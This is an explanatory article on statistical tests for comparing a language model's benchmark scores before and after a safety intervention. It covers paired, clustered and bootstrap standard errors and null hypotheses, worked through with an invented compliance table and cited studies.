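# Statistical tests for whether a safety intervention changed model behaviour on shared benchmark items

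## The question, the data and the null hypothesis

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model intended to make it behave more safely. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual interventions are fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's request) and activation steering (adding a vector to the numbers inside the model while it runs). To judge an intervention, researchers commonly run the original and modified models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or requests, then score every answer and compare the totals.

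A model's total scores before and after a safety intervention nearly always differ a little, even if the intervention did nothing. A statistical test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Chance can affect the scores at several points, and every test accounts for only some of them. Two analysts can run correct tests on the same scores and reach opposite conclusions because they are testing different claims.

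For a long time, most people who ran benchmarks did not use statistical tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described an industry habit of printing the best score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead was statistically significant. Miller's proposed remedies are standard in other sciences, but applying them to language models takes some care, mainly in deciding what counts as a repetition of the study.

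### The score table

The data form a table with one row per item (a benchmark question or prompt) and one column per condition (a version of the model). Each cell holds that version's score on that item.

An invented example will serve throughout. The benchmark has 400 harmful requests, in 80 groups of five paraphrases each. The original model and the modified model answer every request once, and an answer scores 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused, so lower totals are better. Some of the rows might look like this:

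| Item | Group | Original | Modified | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 400 | 80 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **40** | **−20** |

The paired difference is the modified model's score on an item minus the original model's score on the same item. With yes/no scores it can only be −1, 0 or +1, so four counts hold everything in the two score columns except which group each item belongs to:

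| | Modified complies | Modified refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original complies** | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Original refuses** | 16 | 324 | 340 |
| **Total** | 40 | 360 | 400 |

On 36 items compliance stopped, and on 16 it began. Writing $d_i$ for the paired difference on item $i$ and $n$ for the number of items, the average change is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{-36 + 16}{400} = -0.05,$$

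a fall of 5 percentage points, from 15% compliance to 10%. The two totals alone would give the same −5. They would hide the fact that 52 answers changed and that nearly a third of those changed in the wrong direction.

### Standard errors, p-values and false positives

Suppose a study were repeated many times. One repetition might give a change of −3 points, another −8. The standard deviation of those results is a measure of how far a single result typically falls from their mean. Analysts usually have only one study, so they estimate this standard deviation from its table of data. That estimate is the standard error.

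The simplest case is one model's score on $n$ independent yes/no items. If $\bar s$ is the share of items with a score of 1, Miller gives the standard error as $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. A model that gets half of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 40% to 60%. (A change between two models needs another formula, because their scores on shared items are correlated.)

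A test starts from a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that the intervention had no effect. The exact meaning of "no effect" depends on the test. The analyst picks a test statistic, such as the average change, and works out its null distribution, the distribution it would have if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In a test at the 5% level, the analyst reports a change if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The false-positive rate, or how often the analyst reports a change when there is none, should then be at most 5%. A laboratory that tested twenty interventions with no effect would expect about one significant result.

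A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the intervention had no effect and the test's other assumptions held, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time. It is not the probability that the intervention had no effect. If the assumptions omit a source of variation that matters to the claim, the null distribution is too narrow, so p-values are too small and the false-positive rate rises above the nominal 5%.

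### Three sources of chance variation

The benchmark's 400 requests could have been 400 others. Miller handles this by treating the items as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, uses the phrase "question universe". Benchmark items usually aren't drawn at random from anything, so this is a convenient fiction, and it supports only the modest generalisation that conclusions should carry over to a new benchmark whose questions have the same spread of difficulty. In the invented example, the natural unit of drawing is the group of paraphrases. Each group is therefore a cluster, a set of observations that share a source of variation, and the table's 400 rows represent 80 independent draws.

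Item sampling adds noise even when nothing else varies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true/false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each count has a standard deviation of about 5 across sets of 100 questions from the same source, so a lead of 2 is no reason to think either model is better.

Output sampling is the second source. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally picks among them at random; a setting called temperature controls how freely. The same model can refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday. Miller writes the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average that the model would reach over endless attempts at that item and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. The variances of the two parts add:

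$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2],$$

with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of $\epsilon_i$. The term $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the items differ from one another, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average luck within an item. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates, the terms would be 1/12 and 1/6, so that two thirds of the variance would come from output sampling.

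Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this affects refusals. Four mid-sized models answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of several temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the five answers. At temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable continuation and should give the same answer every time, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge, which alone accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 unstable prompts. Flips can go both ways and largely cancel in an average, but 52 changed answers out of 400 are much less surprising given that an unchanged model also changes some of its answers.

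The third source exists only where the intervention involves training. Fine-tuning uses random numbers, for instance to order the examples, so the same recipe produces a different model when the seed changes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, five times per recipe, and tested them on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the most extreme case, models from the same recipe fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That gap of nine points is nearly twice the effect in the invented example, though some of it is probably due to output sampling, since the models were run at temperature 0.7. Despite this variation, the main finding held, as fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case.

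*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows how much scores can vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix the problem before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on fixed items at temperature 0. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, while they estimated the error from sampling 1,000 items at only ±3.4 points. Three runs are few, and the single low score looks more like an occasional failure than variation that affects every run. They estimated that confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, more than they could run.

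Those were accuracy scores, and safety scores may behave differently. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety fine-tuning recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. Because training-run variation depends on the measure, a figure from another benchmark is a poor substitute for retraining.

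Wang puts training seeds in the same category as output sampling. Separating them is more practical here, because a thousand more answers from one fine-tuned model give no information about the model the next seed would have produced.

Some influences on a score are choices researchers make, and collecting more data within the same study does not average them out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts temperature and scoring method in this class. If a study uses one lenient judge, that judge's leniency affects all 400 rows. Repeating the analysis with another judge shows how much the choice of judge matters.

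### What a test is for

Suppose both models and the judge are deterministic, and only these 400 requests are of interest. The modified model complies with 20 fewer of them, and running everything again would produce the same table. There is no chance variation, so there is nothing to test.

A statistical test is needed to generalise from the results in the table to new requests, new answers to the same requests, or new training runs. Each adds its own source of random variation.

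| Claim | What would vary in a repetition |
|---|---|
| These recorded answers contain 20 fewer compliances | Nothing |
| This modified model is less inclined than the original to comply with these 400 requests | Outputs |
| This modified model is less inclined than the original to comply with requests of this kind | Outputs and items |
| This training recipe makes models less inclined to comply with requests of this kind | Outputs, items and training runs |

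The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names two of these targets in *New Report* (2026), which announces its publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt n$, is right for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling the items, and benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of items.

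Wang thinks the narrower claim is rarely the interesting one, with exceptions such as a driving theory test whose questions are public. A safety benchmark can be another exception if its items are specific known attacks that a developer has to block. Wang seems right about most sets of harmful requests, because a deployed model will face requests other than the 400 in the benchmark.

### Two null hypotheses

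"The intervention had no effect" can mean two things. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the original model complies with item $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the modified model does.

The sharp null hypothesis is that nothing changed anywhere: on every item, the modified model's outputs have the same probability distribution as the original's. For yes/no scores this entails $q_i = p_i$ for all $i$. The weak null hypothesis is that the changes average out to zero,

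$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - p_i) = 0,$$

or, for a claim about requests in general, that the same average is zero over the whole population of items. The sharp null implies the weak one. The reverse fails: a system prompt that made a model stricter about weapons and equally laxer about fraud would satisfy the weak null and violate the sharp one.

The distinction comes from the theory of randomised experiments, where statisticians associate the sharp null with Ronald Fisher and the weak null with Jerzy Neyman. In a medical trial each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains that a sharp null is attractive because, together with the observed data, it determines every missing outcome, and any test statistic then has a known distribution. The weak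 null does not specify which patients gained and which lost, so the analyst has less information for calculating that distribution.

On a benchmark, by contrast, every item receives both conditions, so no cell is empty. If the models are deterministic, a single changed answer refutes the sharp null, and the invented table has 52 changed answers. The sharp null for language models therefore has to be about distributions of outputs. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses a hypothesis test with a controlled false-positive rate to detect a change in the distribution of behaviour. It adds a tolerance, so that the user can decide how large a shift has to be before it counts.

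The tolerance answers a real difficulty. Fine-tuning alters a model's internal weights, and it is hard to believe that every output probability stays exactly where it was. Rejecting the sharp null may therefore establish only that somebody fine-tuned the model, which nobody doubted. (Placebo interventions are one response to this.)

Neyman preferred the average because, according to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), he apparently saw little use in detecting effects on individual units when the average effect was zero. This is less obvious for a safety team. If the 16 requests that the model began to comply with were all about one dangerous subject, a better average would do little to reassure the team. Still, papers usually claim that an intervention lowered the rate of harmful answers, and the weak null is the hypothesis that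 contradicts this claim.

In practice, tests can reject the weak null without rejecting the sharp null, even though rejecting the first should entail rejecting the second. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) shows this by simulating an experiment with 70 treated and 30 untreated units. In 62 of 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected the weak null while Fisher's test failed to reject the sharp null; the opposite never happened. The tests estimate the variance differently, and Fisher's estimate was larger. Failing to reject the sharp null is therefore not evidence that every item stayed the same.

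For yes/no scores, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that McNemar's test controls its false-positive rate under either null in a matched-pairs experiment. This classical test uses only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. They also give an example in which a test of the same family rejects too often when scores can take values other than 0 and 1. Their proof assumes that a fair coin flip decides which member of each pair receives the treatment. In a benchmark comparison, both models answer the same item and there is no random assignment, so the guarantee does not apply without a further assumption about how the answers arise.

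## Why scores on shared items are correlated

In the invented example, one model complies with 15% of the 400 requests and the other with 10%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both comply with about 6 of the same requests (15% of 10% of 400), but they both comply with 24. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and these tend to be hard for both models.

This correlation helps the analyst, because subtracting one score from the other removes the item difficulty that both versions share. Correlation among the differences themselves is harmful, because if the intervention shifts behaviour on whole groups of requests at once, 400 paired differences contain less information than 400 independent ones would.

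### Subtracting shared difficulty

Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the variances of the original and the modified model's scores across items, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two columns. The variance of a paired difference, as *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) writes it, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

The product $\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$ is the covariance. For yes/no scores it is the share of items on which both models score 1, minus the share one would expect from unrelated columns. In the example that is $24/400 - 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.045$, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. The separate variances are $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$ and $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$, so

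$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = 0.1275 + 0.09 - 2 \times 0.045 = 0.1275.$$

(This equals the original model's own variance only by coincidence.) An analyst who treated the columns as two separate samples would leave out the covariance, use 0.2175, and need about 680 requests to match the precision that pairing gets from 400. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the unpaired analysis as counting the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

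Pairing affects only the uncertainty of the average change, which stays at −5 points. The variance can fall to zero when the scores are perfectly correlated, Wang notes, but it can't reach zero for yes/no scores with different averages. If the original model had also complied with all 40 requests that the modified model complied with, the variance would have been 0.0475. Covariance can also be negative, which makes the paired variance larger than the unpaired one. The paired variance is still the right one to use, because both models answered the same items.

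Miller calls the reduction "free" and expects it even between unrelated models. Its size depends on how much of each score is random. In one of Miller's examples, two models receive scores that are probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. Each score has a variance of 1/12, and pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. If each model instead gives a single random yes/no answer per item with those same probabilities, the variance of each score rises to 1/4. The covariance stays at 1/24, because it comes from the same items tending to be hard for both models and the added randomness is independent between them. Pairing therefore reduces the variance of the difference only from 1/2 to 5/12.

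When language models pick each word at random, software supplies the random numbers, and an analyst can also have it supply the same ones to both models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) derives how the variance of a score difference under shared random numbers relates to the variance under separate ones. It follows that sharing lowers the variance whenever it makes the two models more likely to succeed or fail together on a given item. An original model and a lightly modified copy look like good candidates, since most of their word probabilities should be close.

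### Changes that move together

In the invented benchmark, write the paired difference for paraphrase $j$ in group $g$ as

$$d_{gj} = \delta + h_g + e_{gj},$$

where $\delta$ is the average change, $h_g$ is how far group $g$ as a whole departs from that average, and $e_{gj}$ is everything peculiar to one paraphrase. Two differences from the same group have $h_g$ in common, so they are correlated:

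$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one difference and $m$ the number of differences in a group. The variance of the group's sum has $m$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's average,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, trace to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would be equally informative:

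$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

For 400 rows in groups of five, the results are:

| Correlation $r$ within a group | Design effect | Effective sample size | True standard error ÷ naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 286 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 200 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 133 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 80 | 2.24 |

The $r$ in this table is the correlation of the changes in score, which can be very different from the correlation of the scores themselves. Suppose both versions of the model comply with all five paraphrases of a request. The scores within that group match, but every paired difference is 0 because subtraction has removed the effect of the group's easiness. Now suppose the fine-tuning data included examples about one poison. All five paraphrases of a request about that poison may flip to refusals together, and subtraction doesn't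 remove the correlation between those changes.

The formula also assumes groups of equal size and the same $r$ in each. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that some passages have highly redundant sub-questions and others don't, so a single correlation is a pooled approximation. (Clustered standard errors avoid it by working from the covariances in the data.)

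### Many answers to the same item

Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster, and they are strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the 150 items from VerifyBench, the easier of two question sets, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median across all settings, a standard error that treated the ten ratings as independent would have been about 2.7 times too small.

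Adding more ratings barely helps, because the effective number approaches $1/r$ as the number of ratings grows. For the least correlated judge, the formula gives 1.81 at ten ratings, 1.89 at twenty and 1.99 in the limit. Zhang and Martinez measured only the first of these values and extrapolated the others. If answers to the invented benchmark behaved the same way, ten answers per request would fill 4,000 rows but be equivalent to between 430 and 720 independent answers.

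Repeated answers to the same item count as correlated only if the claim extends beyond the items in the benchmark. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, and they measured each error in powers of ten. Across problems, the errors of two answers from the same model to the same problem had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers to a problem gave only as much information as 1.10 independent answers. After they subtracted the model's average error on each problem, the remaining errors of two answers were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032.

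A model has a consistent error on each problem, and repeated sampling averages out only the random variation around that error. Ten answers per request therefore count as ten observations when the claim is that this modified model is less inclined to comply with these 400 requests, but they may count as little more than one when the claim is about requests of this kind in general.

### One seed or one prompt for every item

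Answers to different questions should be unrelated once the model and the questions are fixed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, checked this by sending small models through the same questions 30 to 100 times and looking for groups of questions that went right or wrong on the same passes. In twelve runs, every answer had its own random seed, and Ali detected no such groups. (The test has little power against small ones. In simulations it found a planted group of nine questions at most a quarter of the time.)

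Answers became correlated when all questions in a pass shared a seed or worked examples. In one run with a shared seed, every question received the same random numbers, so a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it on every question. The mix of letters then varied from pass to pass 11.8 times as much as it would have if the answers were independent. In two other runs, the questions in a pass shared a set of worked examples at the top of the prompt, and their answers also tended to be right or wrong together.

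This affected the total score differently in each case. Under the shared seed, a pass that chose B more often gained on questions whose answer was B and lost on the others, so gains and losses cancelled. The variance of the total was 0.83 times the value expected for independent answers. With shared examples, the variance of Llama-3-8B's total was 1.51 times the value expected for independent answers. That run had 264 questions whose answers varied, and by the design-effect formula, an average correlation of only 0.002 among them would produce this ratio.

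A refusal benchmark has no balanced set of answer letters to make the errors cancel, so a random draw that favours opening with "Sorry" could push every request in the pass towards refusal. It is therefore a good idea to share random numbers between two models on the same item, but not across items.

In a safety study, the scores in the modified column always share one system prompt wording or one training run. The 400 scores therefore form a single cluster, and a correlation of 0.01 within it would give a design effect of about 5. This correlation can't be estimated from one table, because the shared prompt or training run shifts the whole column up or down, just as a real effect would.

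### Errors that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
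|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more on HuggingFace and Helm, and pairs with the same architecture also agreed more on HuggingFace. Pairs of accurate models agreed more too, even after a regression adjusted for such shared features. One language model from Meta and a vision model apparently built on a close relative of it gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An original model and its fine-tuned copy are about as closely related as that pair, so their scores should covary strongly.

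However, these percentages can't be used in the covariance formula, because two wrong answers both score 0 whether or not they match. The covariance depends on how often both models are wrong, which the percentages don't measure.

Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's errors on each Fermi problem and correlated the averages between models. The mean correlation over the 105 pairs was 0.827, and it was hardly higher for models from the same family (0.833) than for models from different families (0.825). The true answers run from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$, and a few problems with enormous errors inflate these figures. When the researchers used ranks, capped errors at five powers of ten, or dropped the most extreme quantities, the correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.67. All the models' estimates are also biased towards roughly a million, but removing that shared trend still left a correlation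 of 0.60 to 0.69.

A safety study needs the correlation $r$ between changes, because the design effect for an intervention depends on it. The correlations above are between errors, and models that fail on the same items need not change on the same items after fine-tuning. If they do, ten models provide less information than ten independent models would, which is one reason to treat models as the sampled units when a claim covers several of them.

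### How much agreement counts as excess

Agreement between models is often presented as a finding about the models, under the name of monoculture, the worry that they behave too much alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that "too much" has no meaning until someone specifies how often independent models would agree. The simplest baseline uses only the two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

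$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, for a baseline agreement of 58%. If they actually agree on 62%, their excess agreement is 4 percentage points.

Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Their overall accuracy is still 70%. Independent models would agree on $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$ of the easy questions and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$ of the hard ones, which averages to 0.66. The same 62% is now 4 points below the agreement expected from independent models.

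The same reversal happened in real data. Jo and colleagues reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. Once they included difficulty, the apparent excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. Kim and colleagues had already conceded that their measure ignores the fact that some questions are harder than others. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.)

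The models may still be correlated, because difficulty has to be estimated from their own answers, and a question that all of them get wrong for a shared reason will look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among them fell to noise, but the correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. An experiment with 57 small models that predicted people's incomes showed the same pattern. Forty of these were random forests, which are similar by design, yet they looked uncorrelated until the pool included different kinds of model that sometimes disagreed with them.

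A flexible enough baseline for expected agreement can account for any correlation between models. With two models, one can sort the questions into four types: those both get right, those only the first gets right, those only the second gets right, and those neither gets right. Each model's result is the same for every question within a type, so no correlation remains. Jo and colleagues prove that such a baseline exists for any number of models. They advise choosing the baseline from a theory of what should count as expected agreement, and reporting results under several reasonable baselines. They conclude that some monoculture exists in the HuggingFace data, because the models cluster by developer and family instead of by skill, but they could not tell whether it exists in the Helm data.

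Agreement above the simple baseline is exactly twice the covariance. In the invented table, the models agree on 348 of 400 requests, or 87%, and the baseline is 78%. The difference of 9 percentage points is the $2 \times 0.045$ that the variance formula subtracts. This subtraction is correct whether the agreement comes from hard requests or from shared training, so a paired comparison does not have to determine the cause.

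### Mistakes in the benchmark itself

Some shared errors depend on which letter marks the correct answer, not on difficulty. Ali also ran 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions and found a set of questions that tended to go right or wrong together. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letter and not the question, so it did not reflect a shared gap in knowledge. Much of it came from a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so tended to get questions right when the answer was A.

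Wrong answer keys could also cause the correlation, since models that all give the right answer will all be marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their key by flagging problems on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 powers of ten. This flagged 29 of 529 problems (5.5%). The models were right on all four of the flagged problems whose values could be checked independently, and most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were probably not its main cause. The audit can't find wrong keys on problems where the models disagree, and it may flag problems where the key is right and the models share a mistake.

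In a set of harmful requests, the equivalent of a wrong answer key is a harmless request included by mistake, where compliance is the good answer but is scored as bad. Both models are scored backwards on such an item. This doesn't change how often they agree, so the covariance doesn't reveal the error, but it reverses the paired difference. If 5.5% of the items were like this and the intervention affected them as it does the rest, the measured improvement would be 11% smaller than the true one.

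## Standard errors for a paired comparison

Compliance fell by 5 points in the invented example, and whether that fall is significant depends on its standard error. Miller gives unpaired, paired and clustered formulas for the standard error, and Wang and several later papers start from them. On the same 400 rows, the p-value is about 0.03 with the unpaired formula, about 0.005 with the paired one and about 0.06 with the clustered one.

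All three start from the fact that the sum of $n$ independent draws, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $n\sigma^2$. The average is that sum divided by $n$, so its variance is $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$ and its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

### Unpaired and paired formulas

An unpaired analysis treats the two columns of scores as separate samples of requests. The variance of a difference between independent averages is the sum of their variances, so

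$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1275 + 0.09}{400}} = 0.0233,$$

or 2.33 points. The fall of 5 points is 2.14 times as large. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, and a normal variable lands at least 2.14 standard deviations from its mean about 3% of the time. That gives the p-value of 0.03.

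The unpaired formula, $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, is correct if the two models answered different requests. It is also the only one a reader can use when a report gives just the two scores and their standard errors. If the report adds the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' item scores, the reader can calculate the paired standard error as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A SE_B}$, which is why Miller asks developers to publish correlations.

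A paired analysis subtracts one column from the other before doing anything else. That leaves a single sample of $n$ differences:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

For yes/no scores, the two counts of changed answers are enough to calculate it. In the example, 9% of answers changed to refusals and 4% changed to compliance, so the variance of a difference is $0.09 + 0.04 - (0.09 - 0.04)^2 = 0.1275$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.1275/400}$, or 1.79 points. The fall is now 2.80 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.005. (This ratio is the paired t-statistic. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* notes that its square is the F-statistic from a repeated-measures analysis of variance with two models.)

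### Clustered formula

The paired formula still counts 400 independent differences, whereas the benchmark has 80 groups of five paraphrases. If the groups are independent of one another, the variance of the total change is the sum of the variances of the group totals. The clustered formula estimates each group's variance by adding up the group's deviations from the average change and squaring the result:

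$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Bigl(\sum_{j}(d_{gj} - \bar d)\Bigr)^2}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives the squared deviations of single rows, which add up to the sum used in the paired formula, plus the products of deviations from different rows in the same group, which add their covariance. If changes within groups are unrelated, these products roughly cancel and the two formulas nearly agree.

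For example, if five new refusals fall in five different groups, and nothing else in those groups changes, each group's deviations sum to −0.75 and the squares of these five sums total 2.8. If all five refusals fall in one group instead, that group's deviations sum to −4.75 and the squares for the same five groups total 22.8, although the average change is the same.

Suppose the changes within each group of the invented benchmark have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, so the standard error is $1.79 \times \sqrt{2.2} = 2.65$ points.

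| Formula | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.33 | −9.6 to −0.4 | 0.03 |
| Paired | 1.79 | −8.5 to −1.5 | 0.005 |
| Paired and clustered | 2.65 | −10.2 to +0.2 | 0.06 |

The unpaired result is closer to the clustered one only because its two mistakes partly offset each other. Leaving out the covariance between the models makes the standard error too large, and leaving out the groups makes it too small. The relative sizes of these two effects could be quite different on another benchmark.

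Clustering can greatly increase the standard error on real benchmarks. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios are for a single model's score. The ratio for a difference between two models may be smaller, because subtraction removes whatever makes a whole passage easy or hard for both.

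### The bootstrap

An analyst can also estimate the standard error without a formula, by bootstrapping the average change. A computer draws 400 rows at random from the table's 400, putting each row back after drawing it. Each row contains both models' scores, so the scores stay paired. The computer then calculates the average change across the drawn rows and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a 95% confidence interval.

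For a simple average, bootstrapping gives nearly the same answer as the paired formula. Wang shows that the variance of the resampled averages follows the same formula, based on the shares of changed answers, that gave 0.1275 above. Miller therefore considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. It is useful, for example, for an average over 60 languages with different numbers of prompts, where deriving a formula would be tedious.

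Resampling single rows has the same flaw as the paired formula because it breaks up the groups. A cluster bootstrap draws 80 whole groups of five paraphrases each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals from four models in 200 literature contexts, with six pairs of proposals per context. It bootstrapped the same data by single pairs and by whole contexts, and the confidence intervals were 11% to 27% wider with whole contexts. The ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so clustering did not change the conclusion in this case.

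### Benchmarks with few items

All the p-values above rely on the central limit theorem approximation, which is less accurate with fewer independent draws. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that it is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items, but that it usually produces error bars that are far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Many safety benchmarks are smaller than that, especially when the analyst counts groups instead of rows.

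Suppose a model complies with 10% of all requests of some kind, and a benchmark has 30 of them. By exact calculation, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true rate only 81% of the time, mostly because the interval is too narrow and too low when the model complies with none or only one of the 30 requests.

If a model refuses all 50 requests in a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0% for the compliance rate. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling 50 refusals always yields 50 refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a study of safety training in many languages, bootstraps the result for a model that complied with none of 200 English requests and reports an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The exact binomial interval for 0 out of 200 goes up to 1.8%.

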